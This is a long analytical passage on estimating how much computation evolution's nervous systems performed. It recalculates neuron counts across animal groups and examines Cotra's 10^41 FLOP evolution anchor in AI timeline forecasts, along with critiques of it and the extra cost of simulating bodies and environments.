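Ray (2017), in *How many neurons are there?*, estimated the number of neurons in each group of animals by finding a species whose neurons had been counted and multiplying its count by the group's population. Ray used *C. elegans* to represent nematodes because it is about a millimetre long, like most nematodes in the sea floor. The zebrafish, with 5 million neurons, represents small fish.

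Nobody had counted a springtail's neurons, so Ray used Tomasik's estimate of 5,800, which assumes that the number of neurons rises in proportion to body size between a springtail and a fruit fly. That assumption is shaky. The neuroscientist Wulfila Gronenberg warns in the University of Arizona's *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* that a brain ten times larger than another does not necessarily have ten times as many neurons.

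The next table multiplies Ray's neurons per animal by the populations from the census of living animals. The figure for marine arthropods is Ray's neuron count for a larval copepod. The products are this report's calculations.

| Group | Standing population | Neurons per animal | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 5 × 10^20 | 302 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Mites and springtails | 10^19 | 5,800 | 6 × 10^22 |
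| Insects and other land arthropods (upper limit) | 5 × 10^17 | 100,000 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Marine arthropods | 10^20 | 400 | 4 × 10^22 |
| Fish | 10^15 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^21 |

Land vertebrates add at most about 3 × 10^21 neurons, and the people alive today add about 6 × 10^20. The total is 3 × 10^23 neurons (own calculation), and nematodes have about half of them.

Ray's summary gives a total of 3 × 10^23 to 10^24, but another part of the same document gives 1 to 3 × 10^24, apparently by mistake. The upper figure for nematode neurons in that part, 2.73 × 10^24, is exactly the result of using a sea-floor population 100 times larger than the one Ray had just calculated (own calculation).

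The two totals differ most on fish. Ray started from an estimate of 10 billion tonnes of fish in the ocean. If nearly all of that were bristlemouths weighing a third of a gram, there would be 2.8 × 10^16 of them, 28 times as many fish as in Bar-On's inventory. They would have 1.4 × 10^23 neurons, about as many as the nematodes have. Using Ray's figure would raise the total to about 4.4 × 10^23 neurons (own calculation).

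A total of 3 × 10^23 neurons is about 30 times lower than Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25. Land arthropods have roughly 10^23, a tenth of the 10^24 that Shulman and Bostrom estimated for insects. They then added an order of magnitude, or 9 × 10^24 neurons, for other animals. This was a larger overestimate, because the animals they named (copepods, birds, reptiles and mammals) have only about 4 × 10^22, some 200 times fewer (own calculation).

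The billion years can also be reduced to 600 million. Over that time, 3 × 10^23 neurons give about 2 × 10^32 neuron-years, compared with 10^34 from the original inputs (own calculation). Ray estimated 10^32 to 7 × 10^32, using estimates of the carbon in plants and animals in each period to account for changes in the number of neurons. In neuron-seconds, the new figure is about 6 × 10^39 and the old one is 3 × 10^41.

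All the speeds and totals in the table therefore fall by a factor of about 50. The total drops from 3 × 10^44 to 6 × 10^42 FLOP with the simple model, and from 4 × 10^47 to 7 × 10^45 with Hodgkin–Huxley (own calculations). Even a large error in the springtail figure would have a relatively small effect on the total. If mites and springtails had ten times as many neurons, the total would less than triple, and if they had a tenth as many, it would fall by less than a fifth (own calculation). Switching from the model that needs the least computation to the most detailed one changes the total by ten orders of magnitude.

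### How much detail is enough

In 2020, Open Philanthropy published a much longer investigation of that choice, Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can, given the right software. He compared this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

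Carlsmith gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. He argues that a process inside a neuron matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

The human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Published estimates often assume that neurons fire 10 or 100 times a second, but the brain's energy supply makes that unlikely. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.

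The simplest way to model an arriving spike is to add the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. To account for complications, such as channels that open and close gradually, Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Open Philanthropy's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, explains that the same range allows each neuron 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to work out when to fire. The upper figure covers a Hodgkin–Huxley model, which Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessarily detailed.

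He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the probability that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. He adds that he is not a neuroscientist and that the field has no consensus. The organisation, which has since changed its name, still had these 2020 figures on its website in July 2026, with a note that some content may be outdated.

A second method, which gives a much wider range of estimates, measures the computation used to imitate a part of the brain whose function computers can already reproduce, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10^9 calculations per second. The retina is between a thousandth and a millionth of the brain, depending on whether one compares measures such as mass, neurons or synapses, so the whole brain would need 10^12 to 10^15. But the retina does more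 than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the firing of its output cells need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Carlsmith treats these higher figures as weak evidence, since such networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

An estimate based on a neuron model also comes close to his threshold of 10^21. One group trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of a single neuron, and running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron (own calculation), close to the most computationally demanding multi-compartment model.

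Some writers think neurons would have to be simulated in much more detail. In the 2008 study that supplied the computing requirements for the evolution estimate, emulating a human brain takes from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10^43, for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at an associated workshop, participants favoured a figure between 10^18 and 10^25. This implies 10^7 to 10^14 FLOP/s per neuron (own calculation), so even the low end is above the figure for the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Carlsmith notes that strong selection effects probably determined who attended. He also found that the figure of 10^18, for a network of spiking neurons, does not fit the study's own method, which gives 10^19.

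### Putting the two estimates together

A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so if it needs 10^15 FLOP/s, each neuron needs 10^4 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the history of animals needed that much, the total would be 6 × 10^43 FLOP, based on the newer count. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain gives 6 × 10^41 to 6 × 10^45 FLOP (own calculations).

This probably overestimates the computation needed for small animals, because a human neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, while the worm *C. elegans* has about 7,000 connections for its 302 neurons, or 23 each. If each arriving spike took as much computation as in a human neuron, and the synapses were as active as human ones, a worm neuron would need between 2 and 2,300 FLOP/s. At that rate, all 6 × 10^39 neuron-seconds would take 10^40 to 10^43 FLOP (own calculations). The comparison is rough, because most worm neurons signal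 with gradual changes of voltage instead of all-or-nothing spikes, and insects and fish have more synapses per neuron than worms do.

The saving also depends on how the program works. Carlsmith's figures assume that it does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at each step of simulated time. With one-millisecond steps, a human brain would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of arriving spikes (own calculation). Memory is a separate constraint that a total in FLOP leaves out. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a model the size of a human brain, the strengths of its synapses would have filled 10,000 terabytes, more than he could store, so his program had to regenerate the model's wiring at every step.

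Nobody has shown how much detail is enough to simulate even the smallest brains. Neuroscientists have had a map of the neural connections in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020, according to Carlsmith, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to build such a simulation, told him that no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system.

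## The evolution anchor in AI forecasts

AI forecasters mostly know evolution's computation as a single number, the 10^41 FLOP of Ajeya Cotra's evolution anchor. Cotra multiplied three rough inputs to get this number, which is about 3,000 times lower than the total that Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give with a simple model of the neuron.

### How Cotra derived it

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation that all nervous systems together perform per second. Virtually all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to the split between animals and other complex-celled organisms. In a passage that Sempere quotes, she takes a date of about 600 million years ago from TimeTree, an online database of when groups of organisms diverged. She rounded this to 10^16 seconds.

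She based her estimate of the computation on nematodes. Her source put their number at 10^20 to 10^22, so she took 10^21 and assumed that each performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

The period of 10^16 seconds is too short, since it is only about 320 million years, and 600 million years is nearer 2 × 10^16 seconds. Cotra also gave longer periods. Later in the same passage she writes of roughly a billion years, and in an interview with Daniel Filan (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021) she said 1.2 billion. Periods of 600 million to 1.2 billion years would give a total between 2 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^41 FLOP (own calculations). The difference hardly matters in her forecast, because its estimates of the computation needed span about 22 orders of magnitude, as she told Filan.

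Cotra's estimates of 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode and 10^15 FLOP/s for a human agree much better per synapse than per neuron. The worm's 302 neurons get 33 FLOP/s each, against more than 10,000 for a human neuron. Its connections, of which there are about 7,000, get 1.4 FLOP/s each, and the 10^14 to 10^15 human synapses get 1 to 10 each (own calculations). Cotra told Filan that a synapse performs one to ten operations when it fires, and fires about once a second.

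### Why tiny animals weigh so much

On these assumptions, a human brain performs 10^11 times as much computation as a nematode's nervous system, but there are more than 10^11 nematodes for every person. Cotra calculated that the 7 billion people alive when she wrote together performed 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes. Humans did not exist for most of the past, and they were rare before farming. A million hominins over six million years would have performed about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, or two millionths of the anchor (own calculation).

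She concluded that the "average ancestor" was tiny and performed about as much computation as a nematode. The word "ancestor" is misleading because her sum includes every branch of the animal family tree, whether or not it led to humans. Most nematodes of the past 600 million years, for example, have only nematodes as descendants.

Her comparison also leaves out the animals in between. The 10^15 fish alive today have about 5 × 10^21 neurons. If each did as much computation as a human neuron, fish would perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP/s, five times Cotra's figure for nematodes. Fish would match the nematodes at 2,000 FLOP/s per neuron (own calculations). Fish neurons have fewer synapses than human ones, so the real figure could be higher or lower than that. Nematodes, which have certainly lived the most lives, may therefore not have done most of the computing.

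In *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), a review of Cotra's report, the blogger Scott Alexander explained that the estimate treats all animals as nematodes because the others are "basically a rounding error". Cotra made the weaker claim that the animals with the fewest neurons and those with the largest brains contribute roughly comparable amounts.

### Why Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give more

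The table compares Cotra's inputs with those that produce Shulman and Bostrom's 3 × 10^44 FLOP in the simple model. Cotra did not count neurons, so the figures for neurons and FLOP/s per neuron in her column are own calculations that assume 302 neurons per nematode. The ratios are also own calculations.

| Input | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | about 30 |
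| FLOP/s per neuron | 1,000 | 33 | about 30 |
| Duration in seconds | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 | about 3 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^44 | 10^41 | about 3,000 |

The newer animal censuses give 3 × 10^23 neurons, the same as Cotra's estimate. The match is partly luck, because she assumed twice as many nematodes as the census figure and left out all other animals, and the two errors roughly cancel. The true duration lies between the two columns.

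The remaining disagreement is about the computation per neuron. The simple model uses 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron whether or not any signals arrive. Cotra's rate is about one operation for each signal that arrives at a synapse, and a worm neuron has few synapses. With the newer neuron count and 600 million years, her rate gives 2 × 10^41 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the simple model's total (own calculation).

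Shulman and Bostrom assume 30 times as many neurons as Cotra did and a thirtieth of the computation for each (own calculation). These differences cancel out, so the corrected bottom of their range, 3 × 10^41 FLOP, is close to her estimate but isn't independent support for it.

### The anchor's place in the forecast

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and then how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make training one feasible. She based the first estimate on six biological comparisons. The medians and weights in the table come from Anson Ho's 2022 summary of these comparisons for the research group Epoch AI.

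| Anchor | What training a transformative model would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs in growing up, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
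| Neural network, medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems in history performed | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. Alexander's 2022 review swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, but the three neural-network anchors total 65% in both versions.

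Cotra called the weighting the "most subjective and fraught part" of the work. She told Filan that most of her critics disputed the weights rather than the estimates, some because they thought a human lifetime's computation would be enough, and others because they doubted that anything less than evolution's would work. When she gave all the anchors equal weight, the median date for transformative AI hardly moved, but the chance of it arriving within five or ten years changed a good deal.

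The combined forecast gave transformative AI about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The evolution anchor has little influence on these numbers. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reported in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that this anchor alone gives about a 50% chance by 2100. Removing it and redistributing its weight among the other anchors would raise the combined chance from 78% to 81% by 2100, and from 47% to at most 52% by 2050 (own calculation).

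The anchor was influential because it was used as an upper limit. Cotra's hypothesis assumes that human methods and natural selection are equally efficient. Ahuja and Schmidt assume only that human methods are at least as efficient, which makes the estimate a soft upper limit.

Some of Cotra's own evidence might seem to count against either assumption. She compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found the inventions usually worse. An eye has finer resolution than a camera, is more compact, and takes less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. She therefore assumed that a transformative model would need to be ten times as big as her best guess for the human brain.

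But these comparisons are between finished products, while the evolution anchor compares the searches that produced them. Cotra pointed out to Filan that evolution had billions of years to develop eyes and everything else, while a tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a century. Even if cameras are inferior to eyes, the far shorter search that produced them is evidence that human designers search more efficiently than evolution does.

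### Using it as a limit

Karnofsky did not think anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force methods in the report. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he used the report to set limits on reasonable views of when it might arrive. For example, he put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at two in three, partly because the report estimated that people could by then afford as many computations as all animals in history combined had performed. He also thought that 80 years was a long time to solve the problems that computing power cannot solve, such as finding suitable training data.

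He considered the evolution estimate very conservative, because machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. He argued that even if human brains reason in some unique way, people who could essentially rerun the whole history of natural selection should be able to rediscover that way of reasoning.

Cotra's inputs do not support the statement about affordability if it means literally performing 10^41 FLOP. According to Alexander, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Ho reports that Cotra expected this price to fall by six orders of magnitude and then level off, and that she capped spending on one training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP. If the American economy grew by 3% a year, the cap would be about $2 trillion in 2100, enough to buy 2 × 10^35 FLOP, which is between five and six orders of magnitude too little (own calculation).

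Better algorithms have to make up the difference. In the forecast, therefore, somebody may be able to afford by 2100 a task that would have taken 10^41 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. That is a sensible way to count when forecasting AI, but it does not mean that anyone could afford to rerun the history of nervous systems.

The blogger nostalgebraist criticised the report for depending on the assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper. If it does, he argued, there will eventually be enough for AI, even by a method as absurd as simulating 500 million years of evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that calculating the date was still useful. The objection is stronger against the evolution anchor than against the others, because so much computation becomes available only if the trend is extrapolated as far as 2100.

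The limit also depends on whether the method works at all. Someone with 10^41 FLOP could use it to simulate evolution or to train neural networks. Evolution is known to have worked in nature at least once, but simulating it would need further computation for the animals' surroundings. Training neural networks avoids most of that extra computation, but a network trained with 10^41 FLOP might not be as intelligent as a human. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed the report, doubted that the designs available in 2020 included anything like a brain. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she argued that brains have far more complicated wiring, much of it feedback, and can change their structure during a lifetime. A commenter under Sempere's post was also dissatisfied with the use of the anchor as an actual upper bound.

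### Yudkowsky's rejection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He wrote it as an argument between himself and a character representing Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), quotes many passages from it.

Yudkowsky recalls coming across an estimate like the evolution anchor in about 2006 and dismissing it as "ridiculously huge and absurd". He had not foreseen how researchers would train AI. He rejected the estimate because he thought simulating evolution would take an enormous amount of computation and appealed only to people with no idea how to design a mind. He thought anyone who understood how to build one would need far less.

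He applied the same reasoning to the rest of the report, arguing that the resources a brain or evolution used are a poor guide to what a machine that works differently would need. The first successful design might not even have the properties that Cotra estimated. When his imaginary opponent suggests that the calculation gives at least a soft upper limit, he replies that this assumes the architecture can work at all. He expected that scaling up the design of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) would stop producing large gains not far beyond GPT-3's level.

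Karnofsky answered that Cotra had allowed for new methods. She had written that by the time somebody can afford the expensive route, somebody may well have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. New methods would therefore mean her dates were too late, and she weighed this against reasons to think them too early, such as bottlenecks in data. Karnofsky disagreed about whether the method would work. He thought something not too different from GPT would be a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation.

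In another reply, a comment that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, Carl Shulman argues that progress in software has mostly depended on hardware, because researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computing power fairly soon after they get it. If that is right, the date still depends on computing power, even with new methods. But the 10^41 FLOP figure could be irrelevant, since people would find a method that needs less computation long before they could perform that much.

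In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn accepted the framework but gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 3%. He argued that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, is much more efficient than an evolutionary algorithm, and that developers can skip large parts of evolution by building human knowledge into an AI system. Cutting the weight to 3% would raise the chance of transformative AI by 2100 only from 78% to 80% (own calculation). Most of Hobbhahn's disagreement about dates came from other parts of the model, including faster algorithmic progress. In a December 2023 update, he moved his median to 2030 or earlier.

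### How the forecast has fared

Actual training runs still use far less computation than the anchor of 10^41 FLOP. Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly 17 orders of magnitude less. Developers now rarely publish such figures. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and more than 10^26 for its GPT-4.5, both released in 2025, according to a note that the AI model Claude wrote for the LessWrong essay *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026). If the largest training runs have kept growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, the rate Alexander gives, they reached about 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 (own extrapolation), 14 orders of magnitude below the anchor.

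Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to adjust for algorithmic progress since then. Alexander puts this progress at a factor of three a year. Over six years that is a factor of about 700, so a run of 10^27 FLOP today is equivalent to one of 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is still 11 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP. It is well above the median of the lifetime anchor and about two orders of magnitude below the median of the short-horizon anchor (own calculations). Economic growth has not yet become ten times faster, which is Cotra's test for transformative AI, so her scepticism about the lifetime anchor looks justified. The evolution anchor has not been put to a comparable test, and it could be proved wrong as an upper limit only if 10^41 FLOP turned out not to be enough.

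Few people now defend the median date of around 2050. When Cotra released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux", and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) examines what went wrong, using John Crox's 2025 comparison of a successor to Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data. The forecasts were based on effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

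Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became 200% more efficient each year. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the underestimate of the growth rate, and faster growth in computation accounts for the rest (own calculation). Crox put the real figures into the successor model and got a date of 2030.

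Cotra had relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is an improvement of about 70% a year (own calculation). She chose a slower rate because image classification was a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers could work on directly. According to Alexander, later research found that progress is instead slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and faster at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

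The evolution anchor contributed almost nothing to this error. Alexander's review gives it as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's text and his own 2022 review both give 10^41. Ahuja and Schmidt report the larger number from Ege Erdil's calculation based on the Earth's energy supply, which may explain the mistake. The mistake does not affect his argument. If the anchor were 10^45 and had no chance of becoming affordable this century, the combined probability by 2100 would fall from 78% to 73%, and the median would barely move (own calculation). Alexander also remarks that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

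*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* treats this as a reason to distrust the report. The essay compares Cotra to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with the return of Christ at one end of the range and the arrival of helpful aliens at the other. A prime minister would not be reassured to hear that the two extremes cancel out. The essay argues that nematodes' computation has no bearing on how humans evolved, so a good method would never have produced the evolution anchor. This is a sound criticism of a central estimate but a weaker one of an upper limit, because including irrelevant computation makes a limit too high without making it false. Still, an anchor that could be 10,000 times larger without changing the median gives a forecaster very little information about the date.

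Alexander and his critic also disagree about Yudkowsky. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, but that AI has not undergone the kind of revolution he expected, since larger training runs have kept improving models fairly predictably. The critic replies that part of the recent progress came from having models compute for longer when they answer, which the report had not modelled. GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before.

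David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's review, noticed another problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra estimated how far AI lagged behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She would have reached much the same number 20 years earlier or later, so it could not measure the state of algorithms in 2020. The evolution anchor has the same weakness, since its figures of 10^21 nematodes and 10^16 seconds have no connection to 2020. Starting the discount for better algorithms in that year was therefore arbitrary.

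### Whether evolution has proved cheap to beat

Models trained with 10^27 FLOP or less now do many things that only humans could do before. This does not show that human designers search 14 orders of magnitude more efficiently than evolution did, because only one of Hobbhahn's two reasons for giving the evolution anchor less weight is about the efficiency of the search.

Gradient descent has a real advantage over evolution. Evolution makes random changes, and the only feedback on each one is whether the animal reproduced, years later, which is very little information for a lifetime of neural activity. Gradient descent calculates which way to change every adjustable number in a network to reduce the error, and repeats this after each batch of examples. Cotra's genome anchor gives an idea of how much computation this might save. It assumes a search for something as compact as a genome, but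 with gradient descent instead of natural selection, and its median is eight orders of magnitude below that of the evolution anchor.

But part of the apparent advantage of gradient descent over evolution comes from the human writing that language models learn from. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback on every word. Without human-written examples, a model has to learn by trial and error. A reader of the LessWrong essay estimated that the current form of this, reinforcement learning, is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than learning from text.

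The text that language models are trained on took a great deal of computation to produce. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, and if each brain performed 10^24 FLOP, together they performed 10^35. That is eight orders of magnitude more than a training run of 10^27 FLOP (own calculation). The count is generous because many people died in childhood and most wrote nothing down, but it leaves out the evolution that produced their brains. Engineers also took the idea of neural networks from the study of biological ones. Nobody knows how much of this computation a model would have to repeat if it started without any of the results.

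Hobbhahn was right to lower the weight on the evolution anchor when forecasting AI, because human-written text exists and developers can train models on it. A rerun of evolution would have no such text, so the success of language models is weak evidence of how much computation a rerun would take.

Children and AI models both learn with help from other people. A child reaches adult ability with about 10^24 FLOP, while the largest models have used 100 to 1,000 times as much (own calculation) and read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. The comparison is rough, because the models know more facts than any adult. Children may need so much less computation partly because evolution has already shaped their brains.

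## The cost of bodies and surroundings, and limits from energy

As Sempere objected, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. He did not know how much this would add, but thought it could be many orders of magnitude.

### A world that all the animals share

Sempere compared a video game with a weather forecast to show how widely the computation needed to simulate a world could vary. He estimated that Minecraft, a game set in a landscape made of blocks, needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, the combined top speed of the recommended processor and graphics card. For a whole planet with an atmosphere, he pointed to a £1.2 billion weather supercomputer that runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt used a slower machine for comparison, Japan's Earth Simulator, which ran a model of the global atmosphere and had a top speed of about 4 × 10^13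 FLOP/s.

They multiplied each speed by Cotra's 10^16 seconds. In that time the Minecraft computer would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP and the Earth Simulator 4 × 10^29, which is four trillionths of 10^41. They noted that the real requirement would be lower, partly because a computer can simulate weather faster than it happens. The Earth Simulator took 1,518 seconds and 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate one day, or about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second. At that rate, 10^16 seconds of weather would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as the Minecraft computer's total. Even Sempere's supercomputer, running at top speed for all 10^16 seconds, would add only 6 × 10^32 FLOP (own calculations).

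These worlds take little computation because the animals share them. A program has to compute the wind over a forest only once, however many animals feel it. But a weather model divides the air into boxes kilometres wide, and a block in Minecraft is a metre across, so both are far too coarse to represent the grains of soil that a millimetre-long nematode crawls between.

A commenter under Sempere's post estimated how detailed a shared world could be without adding much to the total computation. If simulating the neurons takes 10^25 FLOP/s, the environment can use another 4 × 10^24 and the total is still about 10^25. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre could have nearly 10^10 FLOP/s, and a square ten metres on a side could have almost 10^12. That is about the speed of a high-end graphics card, which the commenter thought was probably enough for detailed physics.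 Another participant replied that animals and objects would keep crossing between squares, which makes it harder to divide the work among separate computers.

### A world for each animal

What an animal sees and feels depends on where it is and which way it is facing, so a program has to compute some of the world separately for each animal. The table shows the computing speed needed if every animal in a group had its own computer running Minecraft. The populations are those used earlier, except in the first row, which uses the commenter's assumption of ten billion human-sized animals. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

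| Group | Animals alive at once | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Compared with Cotra's 10^25 for neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sized animals | 10^10 | 5 × 10^21 | 2,000 times less |
| Fish | 10^15 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 times more |
| Nematodes | 5 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^32 | 25 million times more |

The commenter gave each human-sized animal 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics. For all the animals, this comes to 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, about half of what the neurons require. The two figures are close only because the commenter started with an amount of computation that would not change the overall total and divided it among the animals. The calculation shows that large animals could have very detailed surroundings with an acceptable amount of computation, but not that they need them.

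The commenter thought the worms did not matter much, but they account for all of Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s. A rerun without the worms' surroundings would have no worms, so her estimate would not apply to it.

Simulating even a crude worm body would take more computation than simulating the worm's nervous system. If a program divided the body into 25 segments and updated each one 1,000 times a second, with 100 FLOP per update, it would need 2.5 × 10^6 FLOP/s, or 250 times Cotra's figure for a nematode's nervous system. For 10^21 worms over 10^16 seconds, the total would be 2.5 × 10^43 FLOP. By contrast, a human body that took 10^12 FLOP/s to simulate would add only a thousandth to the computation for the brain (own calculations). Bodies and surroundings are a small addition for animals with large brains, but could take most of the computation for the tiny animals that have lived the most lives.

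Cotra thought that running the model would probably take more computation than simulating its environment, and noted that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves. But she was discussing how to train an AI, which may not require simulating worms. Readers of Sempere's post also pointed out that Cotra measured algorithmic progress in machine learning, and that simulations of physics may not improve as fast.

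### Bodies and the range of possible brains

According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) listed three things that a rerun would need besides neurons: a complex environment, a range of brain designs to search through, and simulated bodies whose sense organs and limbs connect the brains to the environment. Lin did not expect the environment to hold up progress, given how good virtual reality already was, but thought it might take a significant fraction of the computation, though she gave no figure.

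An experiment at Stanford evolved simulated bodies on a small scale. Each run began with 576 creatures, each with a spherical head and a different arrangement of jointed limbs. They all had the same senses, neural architecture and learning algorithm. Each creature first learned to cross flat or rough ground, and in some versions to push a block to a target. It then competed against three others trained on the same task, and the winner produced one offspring. The program had to simulate a whole period of learning to evaluate each body, even though the design of the brain was fixed in advance.

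The computation needed to search the range of brain designs is harder to estimate. Lin suggested defining a set of designs that includes those evolution explored, then calculating how much computation various search methods, up to testing every design, would need to find the human brain in it. But she thought nobody knows how to define such a set, because evolution's range of designs seems so much larger than that of 2020 algorithms. A set defined too narrowly may not contain anything as intelligent as a human, however much computation is used, while a search of one defined too broadly may never find the right design. Any upper limit in FLOP therefore depends on avoiding both mistakes.

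A reader who disagreed with Lin attributed the dispute to intuition. The reader said Lin saw about a 50% chance that the brain has some special design of this kind that people could not find by imitating evolution, while Cotra saw about a 10% chance. The reader considered even 5% generous, given the progress AI had already made.

### Simulating every atom

The largest estimate comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger writing as Meandering Moose. He thought it made sense to count only neurons when estimating the computation involved in a person's lifetime of learning, because the activity of neurons is what changes the brain. Evolution changes DNA instead, and an animal's neurons affect whether its DNA is passed on only by helping the animal survive and breed. Its heart, its gut and the weather also affect its survival and breeding, so he saw no reason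 to count neurons and leave out everything else.

He assumed one operation per second for each atom, 10^28 atoms in a person, 10^10 people, and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^60 FLOP. The essay gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt took to be a typing error.

The factor of 10^6 is a guess. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the mass of all living things at about 2 × 10^12 tonnes, which is roughly 2 × 10^41 atoms if they are mostly water. The essay's inputs give 10^44 atoms, which is 500 times as many but less than a thousandth of the atoms in the sea. One operation per atom per second is also far too few. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so each atom would need some 10^15 updates a second, and the total would be at least 10^75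 FLOP (own calculations).

The blogger is right that selection acts on whole animals in their surroundings, but that doesn't mean a simulation has to include every atom of them. A program can calculate where a falling fruit lands from a few numbers, without tracking its roughly 10^25 atoms. The blogger himself saw little reason to think anyone would run into his limit, since human brains already exist as examples to build on. He concluded that people should be less certain about when transformative AI will arrive.

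Shulman and Bostrom had already suggested that an artificial test environment might work better than a copy of nature. Its designer can include only challenges that reward intelligence and leave out details such as soil chemistry. But nobody has shown which challenges would be enough, and an environment that is too simple may reward some trick instead of intelligence.

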